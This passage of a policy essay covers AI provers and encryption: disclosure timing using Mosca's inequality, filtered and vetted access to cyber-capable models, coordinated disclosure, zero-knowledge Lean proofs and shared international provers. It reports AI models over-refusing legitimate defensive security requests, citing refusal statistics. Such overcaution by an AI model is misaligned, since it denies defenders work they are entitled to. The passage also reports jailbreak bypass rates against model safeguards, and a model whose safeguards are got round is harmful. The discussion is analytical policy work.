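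**Whistleblowers** need no new technology, and the same catalogue rates programmes to protect them as highly feasible within a year. It suggests offering them asylum and ways to report that resist state surveillance. The draft treaty also discusses paying them, but notes that other governments may see this as bribing their citizens to defect. The most important factor is how many people know. If each person independently has a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one of 300 people does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, and 300 would be a normal number for a large training run. The chance falls to 3% with three people, who would be enough to ask a finished model for an attack.

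Rival governments would also spy on each other, as they do in arms control. Intelligence agencies might intercept a message or recruit an engineer, but they would often be unable to show their evidence to anyone else.

### Rules for rivals and rules for one country

A limit on very large training runs is the best candidate for an agreement between the United States and China, because the chips and power supply are hard to hide, many people are involved, and several kinds of monitoring could back each other up. Such a limit would slow the development of stronger general models, and therefore of stronger provers, but it would not affect models that already exist.

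Rivals could also check a ban on publishing new open weights, because publication is public. If Moonshot posted a model, everybody would know the same day, but too late to stop the weights spreading. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also recognises that they give users privacy and a tool that no provider can withdraw. However, neither side could tell whether the other had privately passed the weights to its own army.

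Rules about how people use a hosted model can realistically be enforced only within one country. A regulator can order a company to keep its logs, check those logs against the company's computing bills, question employees under oath and fine the company for lying. That would be enough to enforce customer checks, clearance rules or a pause on codebreaking at three large American companies, though a few determined employees might still get round them. Outsiders could not tell whether every company had kept to the pause in the autumn of 2026, but an agency with a legal right to the logs could have found out. China would have no such right, and neither government can be expected to let the other read its codebreakers' prompts.

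No inspector could enforce a ban on running a small prover, on using an already downloaded model for private research, or on keeping a discovery secret. To try, a government would have to search ordinary computers on a scale few democracies would accept, and it still could not search those abroad. A foreign intelligence agency would ignore such a ban. Companies and universities would be the most likely to obey it, and they include most of those who use provers to verify software.

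## When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Nobody can reliably stop other people from making the same discovery, so whoever makes it first has to decide how much to reveal. Suppose an AI company finds a weakness in a widely used encryption scheme. It can publish the method, warn the public that the scheme is weak without explaining why, or keep quiet. The best choice depends mainly on how quickly users would replace the scheme in each case and how soon an attacker could break it.

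### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, devised a simple way to compare these times with quantum computers in mind. Let x be how long data must stay secret, y how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z how long it will be before an attacker can break it. If x + y is greater than z, the attacker can read some messages that should still be secret. A message sent under the old scheme on the last day before the replacement is ready must stay secret until x + y from now, but the attacker can break the scheme from z onwards. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, concludes that anyone who needs long-term confidentiality should switch even sooner than everyone else.

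The size of the gap gives a rough measure of harm:

exposure = max(0, x + y − z)

This is the length of the period in which an attacker can read something that still needs to be secret.

The inputs below are illustrative, though based loosely on real events. Let y be 36 months if the company keeps quiet and 7 months if it discloses, roughly the change that Anthropic and OpenAI made to their plans after finding the December weaknesses. Let z be 3 months, close to the shorter estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. For a secret that matters only today, such as a one-time login code, x is 0.

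- With a warning that withholds the method, exposure is 0 + 7 − 3 = 4 months.
- With the method published, attackers can use it at once, so z is 0 and exposure is 7 months.
- With silence, exposure is 0 + 36 − 3 = 33 months.

The value of z is the hardest to guess, so the table varies it. All figures are in months.

| Time until an attacker finds the method unaided (z) | Silence | Warning only | Method published |
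|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 29 | 0 | 7 |
| 29 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 36 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

If attackers already have the method, withholding it achieves nothing, and publishing is as good as a warning. Silence is the worst choice until z reaches 29 months, when it is as good as publishing. From 36 months on, silence is as good as a warning, because users finish their ordinary upgrade before anyone can attack.

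For data that must stay secret for five years, x is 60, so exposure is 64 months with a warning, 67 with publication and 93 with silence. The ranking and the differences don't change, but withholding the method now removes only 3 months out of 67, instead of 3 out of 7. The faster switch still saves 29 months.

These totals don't distinguish messages already sent from those yet to be sent. Suppose a spy has recorded a message that must stay secret for 60 months. If the spy can break the scheme after 3 months, the message is exposed for the remaining 57, however quickly its sender switches to a better scheme. Only a later break would protect it. Publishing the method therefore harms the owners of old messages without benefiting them, while a warning prevents another 29 months of growth in the spy's archive.

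### Why a broken scheme is harder to fix than a bug

A patch can't repair weak mathematics in an encryption scheme, because the code already does what the standard requires. Users have to switch to a different scheme, which both ends of every connection must support. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, dates NIST's first post-quantum standards to 2024, so the final deadline of 2035 allows eleven years for the switch. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, writes that military command systems may have to run on the same equipment for decades.

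Parts of the internet can respond much faster. In the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Google and Mozilla announce a move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve, one day after the US government's December warning. Browsers update themselves and already support alternatives. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, Ben-Sasson (2026) wants all systems to be able to switch algorithms without a rebuild. If users in the example could switch within 3 months of a warning, their exposure would fall to zero.

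Ben-Sasson also worries that most of the replacements now being adopted rely on structured lattices. He would like to have hash-based schemes ready as an alternative because they have less structure to exploit. He has a commercial interest, since he runs StarkWare, a company built on hash-based technology. But the arithmetic above does depend on the replacement staying secure, and if it fails too, users have to start again with a new y.

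The value of disclosure depends on how much sooner it leads defenders to fix a flaw. Suppose the owners of vulnerable equipment cannot replace it for ten years, whatever they are told. If attackers could use a published method immediately but would otherwise take three months to find it themselves, the equipment is exposed for 120 months with publication and 117 months with silence or a warning. Publication therefore adds three months of exposure without helping the owners.

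At the other extreme, nobody depended on HAWK yet, so y was 0 and Anthropic could publish the whole attack without exposing anyone's data. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green said there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding such flaws, because engineers are still choosing which new schemes to adopt.

### What a warning gives away

So far a warning has shortened y without changing z. In practice, attackers may also learn from it where to look. On the day of the December warning, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the NSA's advice with its older recommendations. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a great many websites and messages, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less confident, because the NSA had already been recommending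 larger curves and long RSA keys and would probably have listed them even without a new attack. If Valsorda is right, an attacker can ignore every other scheme and put all available computing power into breaking 256-bit curves.

With these figures, a warning is still better than silence unless it brings the attack forward by more than 29 months, the time it saves on the switch. That could happen with an obscure flaw. If nobody would otherwise find the flaw for 40 months, silence causes no exposure, because users will have switched after 36. But if a hint in the warning leads an attacker to the flaw in 3 months, users are exposed for 4 months, until the switch is finished in month 7.

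A warning can also fail because people don't believe it. Suppose organisations would take 12 months to act on an unexplained warning but only 7 if they could read the method. Exposure would be 12 − 3 = 9 months with the warning and 7 with publication. Publishing is better whenever seeing the method speeds up the switch by more than z, which is 3 months here. Google and Mozilla reacted quickly, which suggests that a bare warning is enough for some of the companies that matter most, though a hospital with old equipment and no cryptographers may be harder to persuade.

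### How often two people find the same flaw

Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This amounts to claiming that z is short. There are no good statistics on z for encryption schemes, but there are some for software bugs, because governments and companies have to estimate how long a bug will stay secret.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, most of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered, meaning that two different parties reported the same one. Excluding the small OpenSSL sample, the rate ranged from 10.8% in Chrome to 21.9% in Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

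Other estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw are lower. Herr and colleagues cite rates of 4.6% for Chrome and just under 8% for flaws in Microsoft's bulletins from 2002 to 2004. RAND, a research organisation, studied a collection of flaws that their finders had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of them within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's estimate that such a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average before it becomes public.

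By that standard, a z of 3 months looks very pessimistic. We can treat RAND's 5.76% and Android's 21.9% as constant yearly chances that an attacker finds the weakness, and average the exposure over all possible dates. For a secret that matters only today, silence then leads to about 3 months of exposure at RAND's rate and nearly 11 at Android's. Publishing the method leads to 7 months at either rate, so which of the two leads to less exposure depends on the estimate used. A warning without the method averages less than a month at either rate, provided it does not help the attacker.

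These studies can only be a rough guide to encryption, for several reasons:

- **Missing finders.** The browser and Android figures count only people who reported a flaw, usually before a patch came out. Spies and criminals who found it and kept it are not in the data.
- **Missing records.** Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.
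- **Difficulty.** Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs rewards for finding bugs, put rediscovery at 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. A deep mathematical weakness might be rarer still. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) even uses the chance of rediscovery as a measure of how hard a flaw is to find.
- **AI.** All the figures date from before AI models could do this work, and similar models may repeat one another's discoveries more often than people do.

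The value of z could be longer than for software because the mathematics is difficult, or shorter because of AI. The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI may now have the larger effect, at least among companies with the strongest models. They are weaker evidence of how soon a criminal group would catch up.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on who benefits

The effect of disclosure depends on who can use the published result, as well as on timing. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish a flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object that these arguments rely on special features of software, where patches are cheap, fix the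 flaw completely and are easy to distribute.

AI research has been compared with a discovery about locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier exposed a flaw in the Clipper chip, described how someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key for a whole building. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, one building at a time. A weak encryption scheme built into hardware is closer to those locks than to a browser bug, because fixing it can mean replacing equipment rather than sending out a software update.

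Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would each get the knowledge anyway, whether each could use it, whether a remedy exists, and how hard the remedy is to spread. They reject the excuse that another scientist will soon publish the same thing, because if everyone reasoned that way, nobody would hold anything back. A researcher should instead ask which rule the whole field ought to follow. These questions have different answers for a finding, a method and a prover.

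| Factor | Finding: "this scheme is weak" | Method: how to break it | Prover: a tool that might find such methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Leading states might | Leading states might; most criminals would not | Open provers, yes; the strongest closed ones, later |
| Could attackers use it? | Only after doing the research themselves | At once, if the attack is cheap to run | Only with expertise and a lot of computing power |
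| What would defenders gain? | A reason to switch | Evidence that the threat is real, and a test to run on similar schemes | Tests of new schemes, and proofs about code |
| How easily could the remedy spread? | Depends on the equipment | No more easily than with the finding alone, unless people doubted it | Gradually, as many teams check and repair their own systems |

The people who benefit most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". When a publication reports a weakness without a complete attack, the zone contains a few intelligence agencies and AI companies that could complete the attack once they knew where to look. Nearly all users gain from learning about the weakness, so the case for disclosing it is strong whenever they have an alternative.

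Publishing an attack method helps many more attackers if the method takes little computing power to run. Criminals who could never have found the hidden symmetry in a lattice can still run a program that exploits it. Most defenders don't need the method, since a network operator replaces a weak cryptographic scheme in the same way whether or not they understand the attack. Designers and standards agencies do need it, because they have to check whether the replacement has the same fault.

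A prover is the hardest of the three to judge because nobody knows what it will find. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing an insight helps the most capable groups, releasing code helps less skilled ones, and releasing model weights helps those who could not afford to train the model. Open weights for a strong prover would therefore most help groups that have good mathematicians and some hardware but no large training budget, such as a smaller country's spy agency or a university team that verifies encryption code. While banks and governments rely on schemes that take years to replace, each new weakness helps attackers more. Once engineers can replace a scheme within weeks, the same prover will mostly help the people who maintain it.

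Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main examples are fake voices and fake text, which exploit habits that society cannot easily change. Encryption is easier to replace than the habit of trusting a familiar voice, so their pessimism should apply less to encryption.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Mosca's inequality treats every month of exposure as a loss, but an intelligence agency may see a foreign government's exposure as a gain. The United States has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether agencies should report a software flaw or keep it for their own use. Herr and colleagues explain that the choice depends partly on rediscovery, because a flaw that others are likely to find is riskier to keep. A government that follows this reasoning might stay silent while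 its advantage lasts and issue a warning when it expects rivals to catch up. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the software engineer Andy Wang (2026) speculates that the NSA did this, having long known about a weakness in elliptic curves and spoken up only because AI models could now find it. Wang offers no direct evidence, but the theory is hard to refute while the findings are secret, which is itself a drawback of secrecy.

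Partial disclosure can damage trust in other ways, and people can lose money over a weakness that nobody has used. After the December warning, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, cautioned people about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*) did not find very clear. Bitcoin, whose owners rely on elliptic-curve signatures, hit a two-year low that week (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*).

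Even careful preparation can start rumours. When CIRG, the group that assessed the lattice papers, put up a website in November promising a statement, many people took the site as a sign of disaster. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, argues that at such moments bad information threatens trust in secure communication more than the flaws do, and that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. This advice suits a theoretical result like the lattice papers, but with a practical attack, every month of waiting adds to the exposure unless users are already switching.

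Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of research, and warn that these benefits could outweigh a loss of security. For provers, this is the largest omission. Withholding an attack on one scheme does science little harm, but withholding a prover also takes it away from mathematicians formalizing theorems and engineers checking insulin pumps, and neither loss is included in x, y or z.

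## Limited access, delayed disclosure and shared facilities

AI companies have tried to avoid that loss by offering everyone a strong model but withholding some of its answers. Someone who finds an attack on encryption can delay publishing the details, or prove that the attack exists without revealing it. Governments could go further and run a prover together. Of these approaches, only the companies' filtering has been tried much so far.

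### Filters and vetted customers

When a company grades access, it keeps the model's weights and decides what each customer may do with the model. OpenAI began doing this for cybersecurity in February 2026, with a programme it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and was releasing a more permissive version of its model to people who passed its checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was moving from restricting what its models could do to verifying who used them.

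OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's new Astra model a "Critical" cybersecurity rating, which the company had not given any model before. The rating means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

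Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has all the filters, and Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted. At launch in June, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Separate AI programs called classifiers monitor Fable 5 for risky uses and sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, for which Anthropic has published examples.

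| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Testing cryptographic protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding and debugging | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

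These examples do not mention formal proofs or the mathematics of ciphers. A proof that encryption code follows its standard might count as secure coding, which is benign, or as protocol testing, which the classifiers often block. If Anthropic also applied the rule about flaws that other models would miss to the mathematics of cryptography, it would block the tests that a scheme's designers most need, because they can already run the easier ones with other models.

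The limits on cryptography will probably tighten, since both companies promised new safeguards in December. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies are also testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, to give experts time to respond to any weaknesses. It is unclear whether vetted cryptographers will get a less filtered model, as vetted security teams did.

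People can get round filters. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests that used tricks to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model itself, though OpenAI's separate classifiers may have caught some of them. Mathematics could be harder to filter than hacking, because someone can pose the same lattice problem without mentioning a cipher. A vetted customer can also turn out to be dishonest.

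Whether a model refuses a question probably leaks information, according to Luta Security, a company that advises organisations on handling reports of flaws. If a model suddenly refused questions about one family of elliptic curves but answered those about the others, anyone could guess where the weakness was. A company could prevent this by also filtering questions about sound schemes, but it would then block more legitimate work. Gaps in what a company publishes also attract attention. Birch (2026) remarked in October, in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, that a list of 376 mathematics papers from OpenAI included nothing on cryptography.

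The company does not always make the final decision on access. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* describes how the June order took even the filtered model, Fable 5, offline within days of its release.

### How often filters block legitimate work

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes customers who never ask about security, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for people who verify encryption code. When the model returned in July, Anthropic had widened its "safety margin", a range of mostly harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

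Customers complained about the refusals. By September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it released updated models with which some users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions to their cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Better classifiers may explain part of the improvement, but a company that sets its own filters also has a commercial reason to loosen them.

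Outside measurements are older. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to read activity logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

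The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, and a model cannot check the claim from inside a conversation. This is a good argument for checking users' identity beforehand, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

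The study counts vague answers as refusals, so these totals include more than flat rejections. It covers network defence, and there seems to be no public figure for refusals of formal proof requests. A company could produce one by taking the 451 theorems about cryptographic code on which Zhang and colleagues tested AutoReal-Prover, adding a similar number about ordinary software, and sending them all to the filtered and unfiltered versions of one model. At a dollar or two per proof, this might cost a few thousand dollars.

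Monitoring may disrupt long proofs most, such as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, on which agents worked for ten days. OpenAI warns that its monitors may wrongly stop legitimate tasks, including long-running agent tasks and work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's API stops. If a monitor wrongly stopped one step in a thousand, a proof search of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of being stopped at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

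Blocked users have other options. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which can still do much routine work. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some security researchers have switched to open models, including Chinese ones, which they can run on their own machines. Fable 5's developer can no longer see misuse among researchers who switch, and those researchers may lose access to the strongest tools.

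Vetting projects as well as people might reduce the harm. The maintainers of an encryption library could register its public code, and the company could then allow proofs about that code with fewer interruptions. OpenAI's plan for thousands of vetted individuals would also be large enough to include every contributor to Mathlib, if the company did not exclude any of them for their nationality.

### Coordinated disclosure without a vendor

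When researchers find a bug in a browser, they usually tell its maker privately and agree on a publication date that gives the maker time to write a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the outcome of a long argument between people who wanted to publish everything and people who wanted to publish nothing. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for bugs, sets strict deadlines so that a slow company cannot postpone publication indefinitely. The delay is normally a few months, but researchers often wait longer when a fix requires new hardware or a new technical standard.

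A fix doesn't protect anyone until people install it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) recommends waiting 30 days after a fix is available before publishing the technical details, in line with current practice.

This procedure worked easily for HAWK because the scheme had identifiable designers. According to Birch, they confirmed the weakness and withdrew HAWK from the US standards competition. The problem of factoring large numbers has no designers to notify, so someone who found a fast method would have to reach standards agencies, maintainers of encryption libraries, browser companies, banks and chip makers. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with 20 recipients and 87% with 200.

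The closest precedent may be Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that affected most modern processors. Google researchers told the main chip designers in June 2017, and the industry planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. The news came out six days early because outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and began to work out the reason. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Intel had told some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before telling the US government. Dozens of organisations had kept most of the secret for seven months, but the choice of whom to tell caused a political dispute.

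In 2026, companies took some findings to the US government first. Google consulted it before publishing new estimates for quantum attacks, and *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urges other research teams to follow the company's approach. Anthropic and OpenAI also took their December findings to US officials. At least one other company, Cloudflare, learned something early. Its chief executive wrote that "we were briefed on something".

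Foreign users rely on the same mathematics, so telling only one government is not enough. But most of these users need only the name of the weak scheme, a replacement and a deadline for switching. Every country's cybersecurity agency could receive that information on the same day. The details of the attack could go to a panel of perhaps a dozen cryptographers from several countries, including some of the scheme's designers. They would check the attack and test whether the replacement had the same weakness. CIRG's assessment of Anthropic's lattice papers shows that such a group can work quickly.

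A panel member might pass the method to an intelligence agency at home, but telling only the US government already gives it to one codebreaking agency. With members from several countries, no single government could suppress the finding. Rival states are a harder case. China's national signature standard, SM2, also uses elliptic curves, so a flaw in them could expose Chinese banks as well as American ones. Those banks need the warning as much as anyone, but warning them doesn't require giving the attack to China's codebreakers.

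The panel would also need rules that end secrecy on a set date unless a majority votes to extend it, and earlier if someone else publishes the method. Without these rules, a delay could become permanent. US export rules are another obstacle, because privately warning a foreign expert may require a licence even though open publication would not.

Babbush and colleagues think it is now prudent to stop publishing the details of improved quantum attacks. They note that Scott Aaronson, who has written a lot about such claims, has recently wavered between total secrecy and full openness. Trail of Bits replies that some defenders need the details and that withholding them makes it harder for other scientists to improve on the work.

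### A hidden Lean proof

Secrecy makes a warning harder to believe. A zero-knowledge proof can help by convincing people that a statement is true without revealing why. For Lean, the public part is a theorem T and the secret part is its formal proof p. The owner of p wants to show that

∃p, typecheck(T, p) = true

where "typecheck" is the work that Lean's kernel does. One common way to do this has four steps:

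1. The owner runs the checker on p and records the intermediate values.
2. Software turns the rule that each step must follow from the one before into equations, and encodes the recorded values as polynomials.
3. The owner publishes short codes, called commitments, that fix the polynomials without showing them.
4. A public formula turns those codes into an unpredictable test point, and the owner shows that the equations hold there.

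If the record is false, at least one equation fails, and the two sides of that equation are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With d around 2²⁵ and 2²⁵⁴ possible test points, a false record has about one chance in 2²²⁹ of passing at a random point. The owner also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the test doesn't reveal p. In practice the commitments are easier to attack than this figure suggests, because their security also depends on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve.

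Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh (2024) built zkPi, the first system of this kind for Lean, and designed equations by hand for Lean's rules of inference. According to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in Mathlib, with a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem. The NSA sponsored the competition.

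Part of the gap comes from features that zkPi lacks, such as quotient types, which let mathematicians treat different objects as equal. Mathlib uses them to construct the real numbers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, avoided this problem by running nanoda, an existing independent checker for Lean, inside a program that can produce a zero-knowledge proof of any computation. Their system accepts all of Lean, but it is slow. Lean checks the proof that m + n = n + m in 2.6 milliseconds, while the zero-knowledge version took about 16 minutes to produce. That version took up 4 kilobytes, and anyone could verify it in about a quarter of a second.

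Most of the 16 minutes were spent on a final step that takes about as long for a large theorem as for a small one. The rest took 120 seconds, about 46,000 times as long as Lean's own check, and this part takes longer for larger proofs. At that ratio, a proof that Lean checks in an hour would take more than five years. Faster hardware would help, but for now the method suits short proofs.

Hiding a proof also hides any trick in it. Outsiders could trace the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture to a bug in Lean's kernel because they could read the file. If only a zero-knowledge proof had been published, outsiders would have seen a valid certificate for a false theorem, with no proof to examine. A hidden proof therefore needs a more reliable checker than a public one, and the checker must also enforce an agreed list of axioms.

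The certificates may also depend on the mathematics under suspicion. Wang and colleagues' final step uses elliptic curves, as do many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs. Someone who could break those curves could forge a certificate for almost any claim. Systems based on hash functions avoid this danger, though their proofs are usually larger.

### Google's secret quantum circuits

Google has used a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a new attack on encryption, though without Lean. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues announced that a future quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units of memory, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in about nine minutes. Earlier estimates required nearly twenty times as many qubits. They kept the design of the quantum circuit secret because they feared somebody might eventually use it.

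Their zero-knowledge proof supports the narrower claim that Google has a circuit of a stated size that correctly adds points on the curve, which is the part of the attack that takes the most computation. A public program ran the secret circuit on 9,024 test inputs and counted its operations. It derived the inputs from the circuit itself, so the designers could not choose easy ones in advance. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have about one chance in 10³⁹ of passing every test.

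Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a valid certificate for an even better circuit, although no such circuit existed. The company had found mistakes in the public program that made it undercount the most resource-intensive operations, and its certificate gave a count of zero. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptography. The company could find the mistakes only because Google had published the program. Formal verification might have caught them earlier, so restricting provers could make this kind of disclosure less reliable.

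Babbush and colleagues believe that earlier demonstrations only re-proved known software flaws. Nobody seems to have used a hidden Lean proof to disclose a weakness in encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily have done so in December without naming the scheme, which they wanted to keep secret.

The theorem can reveal more than the scheme's name. Google's claim revealed two features of its method, though experts already expected both. HAWK would have been a worse case, because a theorem stating that someone can quickly find a certain symmetry in its lattice would have shown other cryptographers where to look, even with the proof hidden. A safer theorem would state only that some procedure recovers the key within a given number of operations. But experts would first have to agree on what counts as one operation, as they would for the AES attack.

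Researchers who can already carry out an attack don't need a zero-knowledge proof. They can show that the attack works by recovering a new key chosen by outsiders, which reveals very little about the method. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for attacks that nobody can carry out yet, like Google's.

They could also help companies verify secret software. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) presents a way to show that a confidential system meets a public specification, by proving properties of every state the system can reach. A regulator could then check a safety claim without seeing the code. The work leaves open how much the specification itself reveals. For example, if a specification says that a vault opens only when two managers enter their codes, a thief could learn from it that he needs the codes of two managers.

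### A prover that several countries run

Nobody has built an international prover, so the evidence comes from proposals and other sciences. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues discuss a joint safety project that would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They see a risk that companies would not share their models. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. That would require a worldwide ban on development by anyone else, which inspectors could not enforce against small provers.

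A modest version of a shared facility would keep Lean's checker and Mathlib open, run an open-weight prover on shared machines, and allocate computing time by published rules. For example, a committee could reserve half the time for widely used open-source software and award the rest to mathematicians and engineers through peer review.

A shared facility need not be expensive. Running one copy of the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro on about 20 data-centre chips, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $350,000 a year, plus staff and spare capacity. Alex Gerko gave $10 million to Lean and Mathlib. The same amount would pay for about 7 million proofs at the price Asymptotic paid for its short programs, or 100 searches as large as the one that broke HAWK. Training a model to match the leading companies' best would cost far more, and if the facility rented one of theirs, the company could withdraw it.

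Rival states have shared scientific instruments. SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that produces intense beams of light for research, has Iran and Israel as members, though sanctions have made it hard for Iran to pay its share. Russia remains a partner in ITER, the fusion project in France, but CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. A prover would be more sensitive than any of these, because a member could use it directly for codebreaking. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. A prover's charter could include the same rules, but the staff would struggle to recognise codebreaking in a request about abstract algebra.

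Using an open model makes it easier to admit rivals because they can already download it. Members could take home the finished proofs and the search program without gaining much dangerous ability. If a company contributed secret weights, the host would have to keep them on the shared machines, and members might still train copies on the model's answers. Governments would also hesitate to submit sensitive code, since a request to verify a missile controller would show the host how the controller worked. The facility would therefore suit public software best.

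Another difficulty is how long a shared facility could take to set up. SESAME opened in 2017, about twenty years after scientists first suggested it, while the best open model can change within months. A few countries could start sooner by setting aside time on supercomputers they already own. Members could still run other provers at home. The facility's main value would be to let engineers keep verifying software if companies or governments cut off access to commercial models, as happened in June.

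### The four arrangements compared

These arrangements can be combined. A company that found a weakness could give the method to an international panel and, once users knew which scheme to replace, prove its claim in zero knowledge. It could also let vetted maintainers repair their code with a less filtered model. Engineers without that access could use the shared facility.

| Arrangement | Protection | Cost to verification work | Enforceability |
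|---|---|---|---|
| Graded access | Useful against people who rely on the strongest closed models; little against those with a capable open one | Wrong refusals, probably worst for encryption code, but nobody has published a measurement | Strong on a company's own service, though some users get round the filters |
| Delayed disclosure | Gives users time to switch, until somebody leaks or rediscovers the method | Low; some researchers have to wait before they can test similar schemes | Voluntary, and weaker as more people learn the secret |
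| Zero-knowledge proof | Hides the method, but usually not the scheme | Very low, and it could help companies verify secret code | Anyone can check the certificate if the checking program is sound, but nobody has to publish one |
| Shared facility | Little, because members can run other provers at home | None; it would add capacity and a fallback | Members can control the shared machines, but not what each does elsewhere |
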